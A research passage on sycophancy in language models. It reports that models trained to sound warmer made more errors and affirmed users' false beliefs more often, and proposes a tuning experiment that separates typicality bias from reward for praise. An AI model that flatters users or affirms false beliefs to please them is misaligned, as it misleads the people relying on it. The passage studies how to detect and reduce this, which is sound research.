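Although researchers can adjust praise and agreement separately, ordinary training may change several behaviours at once. Wu and colleagues summarise an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who trained five models to sound warmer: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. On tasks where mistakes could have serious consequences, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warmer models also affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness.

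The models' scores on standard benchmarks did not drop, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would have missed the change. A company might train a model to sound friendlier because users like it, and unintentionally make it agree with users more as well as compliment them more.

The experiment is consistent with the separation inside models. Vennemeyer and colleagues changed one direction at a time, whereas warm example answers can differ from plain ones in tone, praise, reassurance and willingness to disagree. A model may learn all of these together even if it represents them separately. Wu and colleagues do not report in their summary how often the models opened with praise, so it is unclear whether the models that made the most mistakes also complimented users the most. If they did not, a developer might be able to add courtesy without losing accuracy.

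### A feasible experiment

A researcher could test the stylistic and approval explanations directly with an open model such as Olmo 3. They would start from its supervised fine-tuned version and a reward model trained on human choices rather than AI ones, because AI judges may favour flattery when people don't. Ordinary preference data may contain few pairs in which only one answer opens with a compliment, so the researcher should add human comparisons of answers that differ only in their first sentence.

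The researcher would then tune four copies of the model, using this reward:

adjusted reward = r − a · F − b · P

Here r is the reward model's score, and F is the average log-probability per token of the first sentence under the base model. P is 1 if that sentence contains praise and 0 otherwise. The number a corrects for typicality, and b penalizes praise. One copy would have neither adjustment, one would have only the typicality correction, one would have only the praise penalty, and the fourth would have both.

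To set the adjustment a, the researcher would score the same answers with more familiar and less familiar openers, none of which contain praise, and choose the value that removes the average difference in reward. To set b, the researcher would compare compliments with equally familiar neutral openers. A penalty much larger than these values would eliminate compliments whatever had caused them, so it would not distinguish the explanations.

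The test set could contain 1,000 prompts, with four questions on each of 250 subjects. The questions on one subject might range from a routine request about file formats to one that exposes a hidden assumption in the user's plan. Three people who have not seen the answers would grade the questions. Keeping the questions similar in length and free of stated opinions would reduce other influences on the model's tone.

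The table shows what the preference-tuning formula predicts for the earlier example with four openers, where 40% of answers began with the compliment before tuning. The strengths of typicality bias and the reward for praise are unchanged.

| Copy of the model | Only familiarity matters | Only praise matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 64% | 89% | 96% |
| Typicality correction | 40% | 89% | 89% |
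| Praise penalty | 64% | 40% | 64% |
| Both adjustments | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If the stylistic explanation is right, the typicality correction should reduce praise openers and the penalty should make little difference. If the approval explanation is right, the reverse should happen. If the copy with both adjustments still opens with praise more often than the fine-tuned model did, the reward may favour something that tends to follow a compliment, such as a fuller explanation.

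If the compliment began only 20% of answers before tuning, correcting typicality bias would instead make praise more common, as the earlier example implies. The researcher should therefore measure how often each opener appears before tuning and write down the predictions in advance.

With 1,000 independent answers from each copy, the 95% confidence interval around a difference between 64% and 40% would extend about four points either way. The four questions on each subject are related, so the real interval would be somewhat wider. Training also varies from run to run, so three runs of each copy, twelve in all, would help show whether a difference came from the adjustment or from chance.

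If raters reward deserved praise more than routine praise, the unadjusted copy should compliment the questions graded best more often than those graded worst, whereas a habit that comes only from familiarity should produce nearly the same rate for both. The researcher could then block "Great question" in each copy and see whether another compliment replaces it.

The engagement explanation has no column in the table because the experiment uses no data on whether people return. If the unadjusted copy began to praise users about as often as commercial assistants do, a company's interest in usage would not be needed to explain how the habit starts, though the company could still have kept the habit to increase usage. To test whether it did, a developer would have to assign users to the copies at random, record how many came back, and disclose which version it released and why.
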